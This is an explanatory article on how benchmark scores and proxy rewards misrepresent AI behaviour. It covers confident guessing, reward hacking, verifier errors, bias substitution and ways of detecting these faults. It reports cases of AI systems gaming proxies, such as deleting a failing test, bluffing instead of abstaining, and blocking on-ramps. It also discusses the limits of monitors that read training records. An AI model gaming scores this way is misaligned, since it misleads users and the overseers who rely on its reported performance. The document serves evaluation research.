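# Finding where a benchmark score misrepresents how an AI system behaves

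## What a benchmark score stands for and how it can mislead in places

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It has a set of tasks, a *scoring rule* that turns what a system does on each task into a number, and a way of combining those numbers, usually a plain average. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or longer jobs in which the system operates a computer. Developers publish the combined scores when they release a model, leaderboards rank models by them, and engineers watch them during training to see whether the model is improving.

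People who build or use a benchmark treat its average score as a proxy for an *intended behaviour* that is harder to measure, such as answering medical questions reliably or fixing a software bug without breaking anything else. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe how a mismatch can develop between a proxy and its target once people select or optimise systems by that proxy, whether it is a benchmark or a reward signal used in training. An independent measurement of the target exposes the mismatch. A score can be a good proxy over most of a benchmark but a bad one for a single subject, type of request or kind of answer.

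### Terms

A *policy* is anything that chooses an action or answer in each situation, such as a language model or a fixed rule that always picks option C. The *candidate policy* is the one whose score is in question, such as a newly released model. A *trusted reference policy* is one whose behaviour evaluators have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best possible, such as an older model whose answers experts have read through. A *region* is a set of tasks, situations or outputs that share a feature and that evaluators examine together, such as the virology questions in a medical exam.

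*Over-credit* is a score higher than the behaviour deserves, as when a coding agent gets full marks after deleting the test that its program failed. *Under-credit* is a score lower than the behaviour deserves, as when a model gets no marks for answering "3/2" because the scoring rule accepts only "1.5". A *score inversion* is a region where the score ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. For example, a chatbot that invents a drug dose might outscore one that refers the patient to a pharmacist. Over-credit does not always produce an inversion, because a faulty rule that adds the same ten points to every system's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

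The remaining terms concern the methods that look for such regions. A *flag* is a method's claim that a region deserves inspection. A program that marks 20 questions as suspicious has raised 20 flags, but it has not shown that any of those questions is faulty. *Precision* is the share of flagged regions that are faulty, so if 15 of those 20 questions are faulty, precision is 75%. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of all faulty regions that the method flagged. If the benchmark held 60 faulty questions, finding 15 of them gives a detection rate of 25%. Both figures depend on the rule for choosing what to flag. The detection rate is harder to establish because it requires knowing the total number of faulty regions.

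### Guessing and "I don't know"

Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. Two models know the answers to the same 600 questions and have no idea about the other 400. On those 400, model A answers "I don't know" and model B picks an option at random.

| | Model A (admits ignorance) | Model B (guesses) |
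|---|---|---|
| 600 questions it knows | 600 right | 600 right |
| 400 questions it does not know | 400 "I don't know", 0 points | about 100 right and 300 wrong, 100 points |
| Average score | 60% | 70% |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in general form in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, between a model that signals uncertainty correctly and an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The same arithmetic applies to real tests such as MMLU, a widely used four-option exam, where a blind guess has an expected reward of 0.25 and abstaining earns 0 (Ravikumar, 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"*).

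The scoring rule works as intended on the 600 known questions because it rewards knowledge. On the other 400, model B guesses with confidence and averages a quarter of a point per question, while model A accurately says it doesn't know and gets no points. If users would rather hear "I don't know" than get a wrong answer three times out of four, those 400 questions are a region with a score inversion.

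Readers can't tell this from the 70% score, because a model that knew 700 answers and admitted ignorance on the other 300 would score the same without stating a falsehood. An honest model that knew 650 answers would score five points lower than model B despite knowing more. In general, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so guessing adds 25 points for a model that knows nothing but only 2.5 points for one that knows 90% of the answers.

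Right-or-wrong grading also favors informed guesses over abstaining, including on open-ended questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The grader must accept at least one answer from a finite list of candidates, so the candidates' chances of being right add up to at least 1. At least one candidate therefore has a chance above zero, while abstaining earns zero.

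Subtracting points for errors changes the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 1/3, the break-even point is 25%, model B loses 100 points for its 300 errors, and the two models tie at 60%. With *L* = 1, model B drops to 40%. The right value of *L* depends on the consequences of an error, and Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. Whether scoring without a penalty is a fault therefore depends on the intended behavior. It suits a pub quiz, where errors do no harm and everyone wants a best guess. OpenAI has published an order of preference for its own models (right answer, then no answer, then wrong answer) but no numbers.

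The effect is easy to find in real results. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They used the usual prompt first, then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
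| o4-mini, told that only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the usual prompt, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although it gives 3.7 times as many wrong answers. When both models are told that there is no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini guesses too and moves slightly ahead, so the original ranking reflected willingness to guess rather than knowledge.

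A developer who selects by accuracy can therefore reject a real improvement. In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when a check found the two answers inconsistent. For xAI's Grok 4, accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from roughly 47% to 15%. The problem is not limited to SimpleQA, since only one of the ten popular evaluations they reviewed, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real user requests, and under its instructions "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4 out of 10, below the 5 or 6 for a fair reply containing factual errors.

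### Other reasons to distrust a score

A model that scores 30% on virology may know little virology, in which case the score is correct and the model needs improving. But a bad answer key could produce the same score. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions on average and in 57% of virology questions, though the virology figure has wide uncertainty because the sample was small. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, and a model that makes the same mistake as the key gains it. Someone has to read the questions to find out which explanation is right.

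Chance can also produce results that look like a fault. Model B's 400 guesses yield 100 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so chance does not explain its lead over model A. In a region with only eight guessed questions, model B would get two right on average, but about one time in ten it would get none, and the advantage of guessing would not show. Adding questions reduces this noise but does not remove a fault in the scoring rule. Many published comparisons give readers no way to tell noise from a fault. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. They also cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top systems scored so close together that small differences between them carry little information. The US standards institute NIST, using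 data from 22 models on three benchmarks, recommends statistical models that in many cases estimate uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Leakage, or contamination, occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The scoring rule still marks the answer correctly, but it is a mistake to infer from it how the model will do on questions it has not seen. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind distinguishes leakage from guessing, because the advantage from leakage disappears while the advantage from guessing remains. Some test makers keep questions private to prevent leakage. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has a withheld portion, and NIST has started an evaluation programme that keeps its test data hidden from models before they are tested, as PYMNTS reported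 in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Tasks that the benchmark lacks

A benchmark can score every task correctly and still leave out tasks that matter. Checking each of its regions for scoring errors won't reveal this gap, because the neglected region contains no tasks to check.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work this out for coverage of difficulty. They place every question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A model's benchmark score is then the average of its success rates at the questions' difficulties, (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*zᵢ*), where *zᵢ* is the difficulty of question *i* and *s* is the model's success rate at that difficulty. They estimate the difficulties with item response theory, a method from educational testing that fits an ability to each model and a difficulty to each question,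 so that a model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Failure rates alone would be a cruder guide because they don't account for whether the models that failed were strong or weak.

One problem is *measure mismatch*, where the questions cluster at difficulties other than those the user cares about. The size of the mismatch is the average distance one would have to move the questions along the difficulty scale to reach the desired spread. If the gap between two models changes by at most *L* per unit of difficulty, a mismatch of *W* can distort that gap by at most *L* × *W*. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has a mismatch of 0.164 from an even spread. With *L* = 0.5, the benchmark could misstate one model's lead by up to 8.2 percentage points, so it could not reverse a true lead larger than that.

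The other problem is a *coverage gap*, a stretch of the scale with no questions in it. If a model improves only inside a gap, repeated runs will never show it. An improvement across a stretch wider than the largest gap must include at least one question, so enough runs will reveal it.

Sun and colleagues analysed 25 benchmarks. Ten had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap at least a tenth of the scale wide. In AIME24 and AIME25, two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems each that developers often use to monitor training, the five largest gaps together cover about half the scale. Gaps are almost unavoidable in sets that small, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, has a single gap of 0.165.

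These counts need some care to interpret. The paper justifies the even spread as the neutral choice when nobody knows which difficulties matter, so a benchmark built to test hard problems ought to depart from it. The result about gaps describes a worst case. A real improvement would probably extend beyond the gap, and part of it would show up in the scores on neighbouring questions.

The way to fix missing coverage is to add questions. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to match target difficulty levels, and adding three of these to each benchmark cut the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Adding questions would not fix the guessing problem, because the same scoring rule would apply to them.

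### Evidence from outside the score

An evaluator who sees only the score cannot tell over-credit from skill, or under-credit from weakness. To call a region faulty, the evaluator needs evidence about behaviour there that does not come from the score. For SimpleQA, the evidence was a count of wrong answers separate from abstentions, and a stated preference for no answer over a wrong one. The second run, with changed instructions, then ruled out superior knowledge as the reason for o4-mini's lead. For the virology questions, the evidence was an audit of the answer key. In other cases it might be a known correct solution, a transcript of an agent's actions, or the behaviour of a trusted policy on the same tasks.

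Such evidence can also be wrong. A language model, GPT-4.1, graded the SimpleQA replies as right, wrong or unanswered. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes accept long incorrect answers, even in mathematics. An evaluator who uses such a judge has to check a sample of its grades by other means, or the judge's errors will look like faults in the benchmark.

How much evidence the evaluator needs depends on the claim. Claiming over-credit or under-credit requires judging what score the behaviour deserved, while claiming a score inversion requires judging only which policy behaved better. An expert who cannot decide whether a reply deserves six points or seven may still be able to say which of two replies she would rather receive.

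## When a score rewards the wrong behaviour, stated exactly

Take a region *G* of a benchmark and two policies, A and B. Each policy has a score on every task in *G*. Each also has a *real value* there, meaning how good its behaviour is by the standard that the benchmark's makers or users care about. Averaging over the tasks in *G* gives two gaps:

- benchmark gap = A's mean score − B's mean score
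- true gap = A's mean real value − B's mean real value

*G* has a score inversion when the two gaps have opposite signs. When the signs agree but the sizes differ, the better policy scores higher, but by the wrong amount. Comparing the sizes requires a common scale for score and real value.

The guessing example can fall into either category, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let A be the model that abstains on the 400 questions it can't answer and B the model that guesses. The benchmark gap on those questions is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, B's mean real value is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 and the true gap is +0.50, which is an inversion. If a wrong answer does only a fifth as much harm, B's mean real value is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 and the true gap is −0.10. B is then the better model, but the score overstates its lead by a factor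 of 2.5.

The overall gap between two models on a benchmark is the average of their gaps on each group of tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in the group. The overall ranking can therefore be correct even when the score ranks the models wrongly on one group. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.10 in both score and real value on 900 tasks. On another 100 tasks, A leads by 0.30 in score but trails by 0.50 in real value. Across all 1,000 tasks, A leads by 0.12 in score and 0.04 in real value, so the overall ranking is correct. But a user whose requests all resemble the 100 tasks would choose the wrong model by relying on the score.

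A score can also rank two systems wrongly overall even if it ranks them correctly in every region of a benchmark, because it can get the size of the gaps wrong. Suppose there are two equally large regions. In the first, system A leads system B by 0.30 in score and 0.10 in real value. In the second, A trails by 0.10 in score and 0.20 in real value. Neither region has an inversion, but averaged over both regions, A leads by 0.10 in score and trails by 0.05 in real value. An evaluator who checks only which system leads in each region would miss this.

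### Two definitions of reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, developers train a policy by rewarding what it does. The reward they can compute is the *proxy reward*, which corresponds to the score, while the *true reward* corresponds to real value. *Reward hacking* is the informal name for doing well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a proxy reward can favour the wrong policy. Let *J*(π) be the expected total reward of policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with *J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′). In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward.

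The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is an inversion. If it rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it ignores the kitchen but never reverses a true preference, so there is no inversion. Small changes in the rooms' true values can create one. A proxy that gives 1 point per room produces no inversion when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

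The robot's policies in this example are fixed lists of rooms. Once policies can also act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of proxy avoid every inversion: one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and one that gives every policy the same reward. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and remember the result:

1. Suppose a proxy and a true reward never reverse each other, and neither is constant. Some policy is then best by both, and some policy is worst by both.
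2. Let a coin choose the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Any other policy π matches this mixture at some λ on the proxy and at some λ on the true reward. Say these are 0.6 and 0.4.
4. The mixture at λ = 0.5 then has a lower proxy reward than π and a higher true reward, which is an inversion. So the two values of λ must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

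A longer proof extends the result to policies without memory. The problem also remains when we consider only policies whose proxy reward is close to the best possible. For a finite list of policies, however, any true reward has some informative proxy that scores a few unequal policies as equal but never reverses their order. A leaderboard of 20 fixed models is a finite list, so a score could rank all 20 acceptably and still reward the wrong behaviour when a developer trains a new model against it.

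The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It counts every inversion, however small, including those between policies that training would hardly ever reach. Skalse and colleagues remark that a policy with low proxy reward and enormous true reward is little cause for concern, because a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They suggest ignoring differences below a threshold and stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. An evaluator should expect inversions somewhere, but the theorem does not show where they are or how much they matter.

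Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a known policy, called the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes proxies that lacked a positive correlation to begin with, and policies that improve on the base policy by less than hoped.

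In the traffic simulator used by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, the two are correlated. The policy that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Its true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the base policy. Optimising the proxy also pushed true reward below the base policy's in the other four environments they tested.

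Correlation under a base policy is an average, so it can be positive overall and negative in a particular region. It also does not constrain the true reward in situations the base policy never reaches, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Blocking an on-ramp indefinitely is close to such a situation, since human drivers hardly ever do it.

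Closer to the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues can guarantee something. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Let χ² be a measure of how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's, with 0 meaning no change. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)].

With *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a policy at χ² = 2 has a guaranteed true gain of about 0.19. At χ² = 4 the bound falls to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer rules out a loss. The bound applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. It also depends on *r*, and estimating *r* requires true values for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. An evaluator who already trusts a policy can take the sample from it, and can also use that policy as outside evidence in a direct comparison.

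### How accuracy can rank a perfect model last

Neither definition specifies what the real value is. Sometimes the intended behaviour is a spread of answers, and then ordinary accuracy can produce an inversion even if there are no marking errors. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) shows this for models that predict how a given person would answer a survey question. A person may answer the same question differently on different days, so the ideal model reproduces the probability of each answer. Datasets usually record one answer per person and question, and accuracy measures whether the model's most probable answer matches it.

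Suppose a person, when asked what matters most in a job, would say salary 40% of the time, stability 35%, personal interest 15% and work-life balance 10%. In the survey she says stability. A perfect model assigns these four probabilities, so its top answer is salary and its accuracy is 0. A model that is certain she will say stability has an accuracy of 1. Wang and colleagues measure how far a model is from the true probabilities by total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to make the two match. This distance is 0 for the perfect model and 0.65 for the model with the higher accuracy.

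This inversion comes from a single unlucky draw. Had the survey asked her many times, the perfect model would have matched 40% of her answers and the other model 35%, which ranks them correctly. But accuracy can misrank models even with unlimited data. A model that predicts 37% for salary and 38% for stability, and is otherwise correct, has an error of only 0.03, but its top answer is wrong, so its long-run accuracy is 35%. A model that is certain of salary has an error of 0.60 and an accuracy of 40%. More answers per person would fix the ranking only if the evaluator also compared the full distributions instead of using accuracy. Wang and colleagues collected data for that comparison by having 193 people spread probability over the options of 100 questions.

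### Why a record of scores cannot reveal its own faults

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, faults in a score cannot be found from the scores alone. This matters because evaluators usually have far more scores than measurements of real value. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using an automatic check, the *verifier*, which accepts or rejects each response, for example by running a program against a set of tests. A wrong response that the verifier accepts is an *accepted error*, the most extreme form of over-credit.

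The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier, prompts, starting model and training method. Every accepted response is correct in world 1, but some are wrong in world 2. The verifier accepts the same responses in both worlds, because its output depends only on the response, not on whether the response is correct. Training uses only the verifier's output, so the model also develops the same way, apart from randomness. Everything the developers log therefore has the same probability distribution in both worlds. If a monitor that reads the log raises an alarm 30% of the time in world 2, it also raises a false alarm 30% of the time in world 1.

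Knowing that accepted errors exist does not help to find them. Any accepted response could be either correct or wrong given the same record, so a monitor relying on the record must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. Similarly, Moya and colleagues prove that no automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, because the errors and the correct responses could be swapped without changing the record.

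The record in this proof includes the responses themselves, but the proof assumes that nothing in the record shows which accepted responses are correct. It therefore allows every way of dividing those responses into right and wrong, including absurd ones. A person who spots a wrong sum in the record is using her knowledge of arithmetic, which comes from outside it. Monitors that look for suspicious patterns also rely on assumptions that rule some divisions out, such as the assumption that deleting a failing test is never a correct fix. The proof doesn't show that such monitors are impossible, but their accuracy depends on whether their assumptions are right.

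Another premise is that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Real verifiers sometimes do, but dropping this premise only adds worlds that fit the same record, so the limit on detection remains.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) proves that comparing two scores of the same response can expose an exploit only if the exploit changes the difference between them. For instance, an evaluator might grade an answer as the model wrote it and again after converting it to a standard format. An exploit that depends on unusual formatting could then make the two scores differ. The comparison would miss a confident falsehood that gains two points under both gradings, because the difference stays the same.

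Direct information about correctness is more useful. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They then added *audits*, which revealed whether an accepted response was truly correct, and used them to train the model away from incorrect responses that the verifier accepted. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

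The researchers planted a simple exploit in this experiment, so a quarter of the responses contained plenty of examples of it. The theorem behind the correction assumes that the audits cover every kind of accepted error the model produces. The correction would miss a rare exploit that no audit included.

### What a check on a fixed sample can guarantee

Audits supply real values, but usually for a fixed sample of responses. When developers then optimise a policy against the score, the policy starts producing different responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines what the fixed sample can establish about the optimised policy.

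They consider a *reward model*, a model that scores responses during training, with a known bias such as overrating long answers. A developer edits the scoring rule to remove the bias, and the check on the audit sample shows that length no longer affects the score. After training with the edited rule, there are four main possibilities:

| Real value, compared with training on the old rule | No other unwanted feature shifts | Another unwanted feature shifts |
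|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues also call it substitution if real value stays the same while another feature shifts. They prove that four starting models can share the same audit sample, scoring rule, edit and real values, yet each reach a different one of these four outcomes after training. No statistic computed on the audit sample can therefore distinguish the outcomes, even if the evaluator knows the real value of every response in it.

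This is because training changes the probabilities of responses the starting model can already give. The theorem assumes the standard setting, in which the developer rewards high scores and penalises departure from the starting model. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old rule gave one point to each of three kinds of answer, and the edit removes the point that long answers earned for their length. Suppose also that β is set so that a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's relative probability by nine.

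| Kind of answer | Real value | New score | Share from model P, before → after | Share from model Q, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 0.6 | 0 | 50% → 10% | 50% → 10% |
| Short and careful | 1 | 1 | 40% → 72% | 10% → 18% |
| Short bluff | 0 | 1 | 10% → 18% | 40% → 72% |
| Mean real value | | | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.40 → 0.24 |

The same edit improves model P and harms model Q. An audit with real values would be useful for showing that the rule overrates bluffs, but its result would be the same for both models, so it could not predict which one the edit would harm.

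The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Its four cases differ only in the starting model, which is not part of the audit data. An evaluator who draws the audit sample from the actual starting model has more information, and could in principle predict the outcome by reweighting the sample by exp(score/β). Reweighting works badly when training favours responses that were rare at the start, because the sample contains few or none of them. Some results suggest that the gap also occurs in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, produced the weakest policy when used for training.

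They also produced a substitution themselves by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with increasing penalties for length. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not change, so checking only those two figures would not have revealed a problem. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither change occurred when the model was trained without the penalty.

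A matching theorem specifies what additional data is enough. Besides the audit sample, the evaluator needs responses from the policy trained on the old rule and from the policy trained on the new one, with real values and measurements of the other unwanted features for both. The change in mean real value and the shifts in those features then identify the outcome. The theorem follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined, and the hard part is collecting the data. Somebody has to list the unwanted features in advance, and the theorem doesn't cover any that are left out. Evaluators also need fresh data after each round of training, and their judgements may become less reliable as policies improve. None of the 30 published bias corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to establish success.

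### A robot planner whose scorer passed its checks

Optimisation can exploit a score without any training of the policy. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested simulated robots that choose their actions by search. At each step, the planner generated 256 candidate plans by adding noise to the actions of a competent policy that had learned to imitate demonstrations. A *scorer*, a small neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded movements, rated the candidates. Gentle search averaged over many plans, while hard search relied almost entirely on the top-rated ones. The planner used the simulator's true physics, so the researchers could attribute failures to the scorer.

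The usual check on a scorer is its accuracy on comparisons set aside from training. For the task of opening a drawer, that check looked good:

| Source of the comparisons | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | True return with gentle search (drawer opened) | True return with hard search (drawer opened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic | 0.88 | 707 (18 of 20 runs) | 504 (11 of 20) |
| 300 from a person | 0.97 | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |

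The copied policy scored 898 without any search and opened the drawer every time. Hard search with the true reward scored 1,090, so search itself was useful. The damage was greatest with the most accurate scorer.

Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because it was measured on different comparisons from those the planner had to make. Across the planner's own candidates, the 500-comparison scorer's ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return. Conversely, a scorer for a hopping robot had a correlation with true reward of 0.08 on its labelled data and 0.66 on the planner's candidates. With the human comparisons, part of the problem was 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. Accuracy counted only the pairs the person had decided, but the planner also had to order the close ones. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer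 in 6 of 10 runs.

They show mathematically why harder search is riskier. Let σ be the spread of the scorer's errors across the candidates. If the planner averages over the best *k* of *N* plans, its estimate of its gain can be wrong by up to σ × √(*N*/*k* − 1). The multiplier is about 1.7 for the best 64 of 256 plans and about 16 for the single best plan.

On a window-opening task, however, search improved true return at every number of comparisons tested. The experiments used simulated robots, small networks and two human labellers, and most results rest on ten runs, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over to other systems. The mismatch between held-out accuracy and performance on the planner's candidates is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both directions.

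Checking the scorer on the planner's own candidates worked much better. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of candidates by true return, measured how often the scorer's rankings matched, and limited the search accordingly. On the drawer and plate-sliding tasks, this kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return and succeeded in every run. On a real robot, a person would have to do the ranking. When the person who had labelled the drawer scorer's training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, because the check could not detect mistakes the scorer had learned from that person. When a different person ranked the pairs, the robot opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

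## Head-to-head comparison with a trusted reference policy

Driving, customer service and network defence allow many acceptable courses of action, so it makes more sense to compare a candidate policy with another policy than to check its work against a single correct answer. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced an early test of this approach, called Polynomaly. It supplies a trusted policy and a set of unfamiliar ones, and a detector must identify the policies with poor true reward without seeing that reward.

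### Polynomaly

Pan and colleagues trained policies in four simulated environments with nine faulty proxy rewards, using neural networks of different sizes. With five of the proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew, abruptly in four of those cases. In one of those four, which Laidlaw and colleagues later studied, small networks learned to merge the controlled cars onto a motorway by slightly slowing its traffic. Only the larger networks blocked the on-ramp by stopping the cars there.

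Polynomaly covers four combinations of traffic network and faulty proxy, plus a simulated COVID epidemic in which the policy sets the level of restrictions. The researchers estimated each policy's true reward from 5 runs in traffic or 32 in the epidemic. One author then labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the others. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous policies, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Of the remaining 74 policies, 38 are problematic.

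As the trusted policy for each combination, they chose a small or medium network, because these earned reasonable true reward without exploiting the proxy. The detectors they tried work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy and record the situations it reaches.
2. At regular intervals, take the probabilities that the unknown policy gives to each action, and the probabilities that the trusted policy would give in the same situation.
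3. Compute the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Reduce the distances from the whole run to one number, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

Two distances were tried, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. For probabilities *P* and *Q* with average *M*, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The Hellinger distance, in the form used here, is ½Σ(√*p* − √*q*)². If a car can only brake or accelerate, and the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.1 while the unknown policy brakes with probability 0.9, the Hellinger distance is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 0.69.

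The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Environment and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
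| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck traffic, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scores below 60% in at least one case. On the blocked on-ramp, where speed replaces commute time, the mean distances are barely better than guessing. The range does better there and in the epidemic, possibly because one extreme departure raises the range but hardly changes an average over a long run. Pan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

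The samples are also small. With 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, there are only 21 pairs to rank, so 81.0% means 17 pairs were ranked correctly. The paper also reports each detector's best F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. In the row with 7 problematic policies out of 10, all three detectors reach 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies.

Polynomaly's detectors classify whole policies. That is enough to decide whether to deploy a policy, but it doesn't show where the proxy is wrong. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) examines individual episodes instead. One of its detectors learns the usual ratio of proxy reward to true reward from normal episodes and flags episodes whose ratio is far from it. Unlike Polynomaly's detectors, it needs a true reward for every episode.

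Action probabilities are also a poor measure of a language model's behaviour, since two replies can give the same advice in different words. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that classical anomaly detection is inadequate for current language models because their exploits have moved from surface patterns to learned strategies. It recommends analysing the meaning of outputs and the models' internal states. A head-to-head comparison can partly avoid the problem of varied wording by comparing decisions and their consequences.

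### Comparing two policies region by region

To find faults in a score, an evaluator can apply the same idea within each region and add the score itself to the comparison:

1. Divide the benchmark into regions before looking at any scores, for example by type of request.
2. Read a sample of the reference policy's runs in each region. Where its behaviour is not acceptable, find another reference.
3. Start the candidate and the reference from the same situations, with the same task, the same simulated user and the same random events, and let each act on its own until the end.
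4. Subtract the reference's score from the candidate's in each pair of runs. Average these differences within each region and compute the standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs.
5. Measure how far the two policies' behaviour differs, such as the share of pairs that end in different decisions.
6. Flag regions by a selection rule fixed in advance.
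7. Ask people to judge which run in each pair is better, without showing them the scores or which policy produced which run.

Running both policies from the same starts makes the comparison more precise, because some situations are harder than others for any policy. Suppose each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 40, and the correlation between the two policies' scores on the same starts is 0.72. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of about 30, so 100 pairs give a standard error of about 3 for the mean difference. With separate starts for each policy, the standard error would be about 5.7, and the evaluator would need about 3.6 times as many runs to reduce it to 3.

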